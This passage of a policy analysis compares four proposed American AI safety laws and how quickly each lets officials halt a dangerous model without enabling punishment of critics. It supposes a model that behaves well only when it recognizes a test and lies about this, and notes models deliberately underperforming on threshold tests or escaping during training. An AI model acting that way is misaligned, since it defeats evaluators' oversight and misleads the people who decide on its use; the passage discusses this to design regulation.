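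The confidential information is harder to deal with, because a regulator's files might describe how to get around a model's safeguards, and every extra reader makes a leak more likely. The groups' representatives would need security clearance and couldn't tell their own members everything they had learned. Giving the groups a veto would let one stubborn group hold up an urgent decision. A right to object publicly and go to court achieves most of what a veto would, with less delay.

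### Limits on officials

These designs do little to stop a government from misusing its own power. Legislators usually address that risk by limiting what officials can do, how they can do it and for how long.

| Limit | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published criteria | Treating a critic worse than a friend | Officials choose whose models to examine |
| Written reasons | Inventing a justification afterwards | Officials cite national security and say little else |
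| Court review | Keeping an unlawful order in force | The ruling comes too late |
| Fixed terms for officials | Replacing a regulator who won't cooperate | The president fires the regulator anyway |
| A waiting period before joining the industry | Trading leniency for a job | Experts decline to work for the government |
| Expiry dates | Keeping emergency powers indefinitely | Opponents let a useful law lapse |
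| A second regulator | Controlling policy through one agency | Companies pick the more lenient one |

Requirements to give written reasons and court review work best together, because a judge can check the reasons. In the Pentagon dispute, a law requiring reasons before an order took effect would have exposed the weakness of the government's case in February instead of August.

Fixed terms look weaker than they once did. In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms were up, although the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

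Expiry dates can help the industry as easily as the public. Since 2007 the American government had run a programme to keep terrorists from stealing or attacking dangerous chemicals, with powers to inspect the riskiest plants, but Congress had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 a single senator blocked a quick renewal and the programme lapsed, even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. An AI company that wanted to end a safety law would find it much easier to block a renewal than to win a repeal. Short expiry dates therefore suit orders against a particular company but not developers' basic safety duties. Legislators could require reviews of those duties while keeping the duties in force if Congress failed to act.

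A second regulator helps only if companies have to satisfy both. Before the financial crisis, American lenders could often choose their supervisor by changing their legal form. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That agency was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of its revenue. Countrywide nearly collapsed, Washington Mutual failed, and Congress abolished the agency in 2010. State and federal AI regulators with overlapping powers would avoid this problem, because a developer couldn't escape California's law by registering with a federal regulator.

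### Acting quickly without a free hand

Nearly all of these limits take time, so officials who have to publish reasons, consult outside groups and wait for a judge may act too late against a dangerous model. But if they can act at once and explain later, they can punish a critic before anyone is able to stop them, as the Fable 5 order showed.

The cost of each mistake depends on when the review happens. Suppose a dangerous model has a 0.01% chance each day of causing $1 trillion in harm, so each day of delay has an expected cost of $100 million. Suppose also that taking a safe model offline costs its developer and customers $20 million a day. The table compares three procedures, assuming the review always reaches the right answer.

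| Procedure | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if the order is unjustified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 30-day review before officials can act | $3 billion | None |
| Officials act at once, and a court rules after six months | None | About $3.6 billion |
| Officials act at once, and the order ends after seven days unless a court confirms it | None | $140 million |

With these illustrative figures, reviewing first is better than the seven-day order only if more than about 96% of orders are unjustified. The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because a short order limits the harm from misuse, and the danger continues during a long review.

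Officials could misuse this power to coerce a company, not just reduce its revenue. A week offline at the time of a launch might be enough to make the company give in to an improper demand, and officials could issue one seven-day order after another. The law would need to forbid a second order based on the same evidence. It could also make the government compensate a company if a court found that officials had no reasonable basis for acting. A court could hardly settle a hard technical question in a week, so it would have to decide only whether the evidence justified a longer pause.

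Deciding more in advance also saves time. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from the rules that make banks hold more capital as they take more risk. A model that crossed a preset danger threshold would immediately face tighter controls, such as network isolation or limits on its tools. Independent working groups would already have agreed how to respond to each kind of threat, and company staff would have to recuse themselves when their own employer was involved. Because the thresholds would apply to every developer, officials would have less chance to single one out.

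The weak point is the test that triggers the controls. A developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and some models can recognize a test and deliberately do badly on it. Mehta would therefore base the ordinary requirements on longer-term measures, including how much expert testing a model has had. He would give testing more weight if the testers were independent and had better access. He provisionally counts an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals as equal to five hours through the public interface.

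Requiring two bodies to agree before anyone can act is a less attractive safeguard. If an agency and an independent technical board each recognize a real danger 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will recognize it only 64% of the time, but at least one will recognize it 96% of the time. The law could therefore let either body start a short suspension and require both to agree to extend it, once they had more evidence. This arrangement would also make it harder for one captured body to protect a dangerous model, or for one politicized body to keep a safe model off the market.

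These procedures work much better if someone trustworthy has already examined the model. Evaluators working inside Anthropic could have checked Amazon's claim about Fable 5 within hours. If a public body had assigned them at random and paid them from a common fund, both the government and the company would have had less reason to doubt their findings.

Even a seven-day order may come too late for a model that breaks out during training, because officials would first have to hear about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A law could give the evaluators some influence by letting them pause a training run for a day or two while the regulator decided what to do. Companies would then have a stronger reason to want friendly evaluators, so it would be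 even more important to keep companies from choosing them.

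## One dangerous model under four proposed American laws

In late 2026, four proposals for a federal AI safety law were circulating in Congress. They differ on who should be able to stop a dangerous model and how quickly.

- Representative Lori Trahan wrote the revised FRONTIER Act. It follows a July bill of the same name that she wrote with Jay Obernolte.
- Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.
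- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on November 19, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
- Anthropic had been showing its own draft to legislators when Politico published it on October 16.

None of the four proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, and President Trump could still veto any bill it passed.

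### How FRONTIER changed

FRONTIER began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered AI literacy and the workforce, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Independent verification organizations would have reported to CAISI at least twice a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block a product if one of these organizations found it too dangerous to release.

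Seven weeks later, in July, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unlike the June draft, it lets the Commerce Secretary stop a model by emergency order without going to court first. It also replaces the June draft's three-year block on state laws with a narrower one that has no expiry date and covers only state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

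The July bill improves on California's SB 53 in one respect, by requiring developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore probably have been reportable.

Other parts are weaker. The regulator can raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but can't lower it, so the law couldn't adapt if smaller models became dangerous. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. Members of the public, presumably including employees, can report safety incidents confidentially, but the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates the official who would run the system, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI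 Security, in a single line of its definitions.

In August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee session in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 as its last action.

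The revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, as do MONITOR and SAFE. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It may also lose the bill some support. Avoiding a patchwork of state rules was part of the case for the July bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Obernolte hasn't formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. But a Republican can support a federal law that doesn't preempt state laws. Maloy praises SAFE for leaving Utah room to set its own safeguards.

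### The proposals side by side

The table compares the four proposals. Entries marked "July" describe the July version of FRONTIER, and Trahan's revision may have changed those details.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the standard | No binding federal safety standards; Commerce sets rules for evaluators and for what safety frameworks must contain (July) | A new regulator in Commerce | The federal government | Nobody in government |
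| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Outside evaluators who certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary (July) | Commerce | Commerce Secretary | A federal court |
| By what procedure | Emergency order (July) | Refusing approval before release | Blocking release, or an emergency order | Commerce petitions the court |
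| Who can appeal | The developer, first to Commerce and later to a court (July) | The developer, under general administrative law unless the bill provides another route | The developer, under general administrative law unless the bill provides another route | Presumably either side, to a higher court |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if they govern frontier AI safety |
| When the powers begin | Emergency orders at once; outside assessments perhaps 18 months later (July) | Once the regulator can run evaluations | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Potentially soon, since evaluators need no licence |

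### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a company is using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. An outside evaluator finds that the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and that it lies about this when asked. The company thinks the test was badly designed and wants to keep using the model.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company wouldn't have to report this as a safety incident. Like SB 53, the bill counts deception only if the model directs it at its developer outside "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exception makes sense because researchers provoke deception to study it, and a duty to report every case would discourage them. But deceptive behaviour in a test may be the only warning anyone gets.

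The government would hear about it from the evaluator instead. The bill requires the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organization as their evaluator, which must also examine models they use only internally. If the evaluator decides the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before acting, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The table shows the slowest timetable the bill allows if the Secretary issues an order as soon as the evaluator's warning arrives.

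| Day | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The evaluator decides that the risk is imminent |
| 3 | The evaluator tells the Secretary, who orders the company to stop using the model |
| 13 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 43 | Last day for the Secretary to rule on the company's objections |
| 48 | The order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which lasts up to 90 days and is renewable |

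So the government could stop the model in three days or less, and the company's disagreement wouldn't delay it. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, later models that the company trained largely on the model's outputs. This matters because the model may be helping to build its successor.

It all depends on the word "imminent". If the evaluator thinks the deception is serious but not an immediate threat, things move much more slowly:

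1. If the finding contradicts an earlier favourable report, the evaluator has seven days to send a new one to the company and the regulator. Otherwise it can wait for its next regular report, which might be almost six months away.
2. After a report of the urgent kind, the company has seven days to explain what it will do.
3. The evaluator has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. The company sends its response and the evaluator's opinion to the regulator, no later than 21 days after it received the report.

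The bill requires evaluators to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but a company whose model fails that assessment can keep using it without penalty. The penalties, up to $1 million a day, are for violations such as not hiring an evaluator, withholding information or missing a deadline.

Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defends FRONTIER's approach. It favors having licensed evaluators judge whether each company's framework is adequate over writing detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices change. The Washington Examiner article makes the related point that the government can't simply run the necessary tests itself, because those tests don't exist yet.

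Those are good reasons not to write tests into a statute, but not for letting a company ignore the evaluator it was required to hire. Congress could leave the tests to the evaluators and still require a company to follow an adverse finding until the regulator rules on it.

The July bill does give evaluators some reason to speak up. An evaluator loses its licence if models it approved turn out to be too dangerous, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. But the company chooses its evaluator, so an evaluator that declares an emergency may lose its client. The bill also shields evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the licence is the main thing they stand to lose.

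A smaller company might have no such evaluator. The requirement applies only to a developer that, over three years, has earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales would be exempt, as it would be under SB 53.

Under SAFE, the evaluators work for the government, so the government would know about the deception the day they found it. They would also test models before a company used them internally, and might well find the problem before the research began. CAISI could require the company to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three congressional proposals, and it clearly is in this case.

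But most of SAFE wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, about three years of progress at the old pace would happen in that time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but would have no evaluators inside the company to say when one was needed. Jacobs also says the emergency power is for "serious and immediate danger", which may not cover a model that has so far only lied in a test.

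In SAFE's defence, the government needs time to write standards and hire people who can apply them. FRONTIER might not be faster. Under the July bill, Commerce has 180 days to write the rules for evaluators. Companies have a year to hire an evaluator, starting when Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client. If Commerce used its full 180 days, companies could go 18 months or more without an assessment.

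Still, SAFE's evaluators could start work before its standards are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside evaluators access in autumn 2026 without waiting for a law, so there's little reason for government evaluators to wait 18 months for it. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the draft, and Beyer says Congress needs to act swiftly.

MONITOR is harder to apply to this case because its main power is to block a model's release, and this company isn't trying to release one. The verification organization might discover the deception, but requiring approval before release wouldn't by itself stop the company from using the model in its own laboratory. Officials would also need the power to block internal use. Schiff does seem interested in what happens inside laboratories. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent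 monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring them.

Anthropic's draft would probably be the slowest. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator. Courts can act within days in an emergency, but a judge would find it unusually hard to quickly settle a dispute over whether a model is deceptive or a test is flawed.

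The draft also requires the court to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking it. A sensible judge would consider that harm anyway, since the danger is the reason for the petition, but Congress could easily add it to what the court must consider.

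The evaluators are a bigger problem. They would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicts that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, as credit rating agencies and Gujarat's pollution auditors did. An evaluator chosen that way might not look hard enough to find the deception.

The states couldn't step in if the federal system failed. The draft overrides their frontier safety laws and is also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had called the July version of FRONTIER the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. She objected that Anthropic's draft would override state laws without creating federal rules that could change over time.

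Hashim does think the draft handles company security better than the July version of FRONTIER, and it has provisions on models that escape containment and on automated AI research, which are the dangers in this case. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. The promised revision covers only wording, though, and the requirement to go to court looks like a deliberate choice.

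### A safe model whose maker has criticized officials

Now suppose a model is safe, but its developer's chief executive has attacked the administration on television. Officials want to keep the model off the market for a few months as punishment.

MONITOR would make it easiest for officials to keep a model off the market, because they wouldn't have to issue an order. A model can't go on sale without approval, so they could just keep asking for more tests. Courts can order an agency to act if it delays unreasonably, but such a case could easily last longer than the model stays at the frontier. The law would protect the company much better if it set a deadline for each decision and treated a missed deadline as approval.

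Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That is a serious objection for anyone who distrusts that approach, but it is also the best argument for the bill, because officials are already influencing releases through a secret framework. Under MONITOR, the company would at least have an independent evaluator's report that its model was safe, and a statute to cite in court.

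SAFE gives the executive branch the power to set standards, run tests and block models. Officials could pressure the evaluators or tighten the limits on how fast the company's capabilities may grow. The evaluators might resist, and their test results would weaken the government's case if they had found nothing wrong. The sponsors also promise due process, which needs to include access to those results and a quick route to a judge, because no outside organization would have tested the model under this law.

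The July version of FRONTIER has more written protections than one would expect from a bill that lets a single official stop a model:

- The Secretary must describe the danger and state what would end the order.
- At the hearing, the company can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to justify the order.
- Congress gets a copy within three days.
- The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same use of the model without materially different facts.

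It also tries to stop officials from using the older powers they used against Anthropic. No one in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. A developer could go straight to court over any other attempt. The clause is valuable, but officials could give a different reason, as they did in the Fable 5 order and the Pentagon dispute. The company would then have to persuade a judge that the real reason was catastrophic risk, or challenge the order under the older law.

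The worst gap is that no judge can review a provisional order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one. Officials who only wanted to hurt the company could let the provisional order run for up to 45 days and never issue a final order. If the company asked for a hearing on the first day and the Secretary ruled on time, the maximum would fall to about 37 days, but the Secretary runs that hearing or chooses the person who does. Courts could still hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional, but they might not hear a claim that officials had used it to punish criticism, because that is a complaint about one order.

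The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under the July bill, officials could have issued a similar one as a provisional order and withdrawn it before any court could examine it. At the $20 million a day assumed earlier, 45 days offline would cost $900 million, compared with $140 million for an order that expires after seven days unless a court confirms it. A company couldn't realistically ignore the order, since the penalty is up to $10 million a day and people who willfully break it face up to ten years in prison.

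The definition of "imminent" adds to the danger. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that any serious existing risk is "present", even if the harm might be years away. That reading would help the government deal with the deceptive model, whose danger is real but whose timing is hard to predict. It would also give hostile officials an excuse to stop almost any frontier model.

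Anthropic's draft protects the critic best. Officials would need to convince a judge before the model went offline, and the judge wouldn't have to defer to them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this shows that Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. The Pentagon dispute and the Fable 5 order do give Anthropic reason to be afraid. But the kind of law that Dario Amodei called for in June depended on the findings of outside assessors, and it would be much harder to use if courts didn't have to defer to those findings.

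Most of the rules that stop the deceptive model quickly also leave the critic exposed, but part of that conflict is avoidable. FRONTIER could keep the Secretary's power to act on the third day and let a judge hear a challenge within a week. Anthropic's draft could let Commerce suspend a model for a few days while it prepared its petition, and require the judge to take a licensed evaluator's findings seriously. Either change would slow an official with a grudge without giving a dangerous model much more time.
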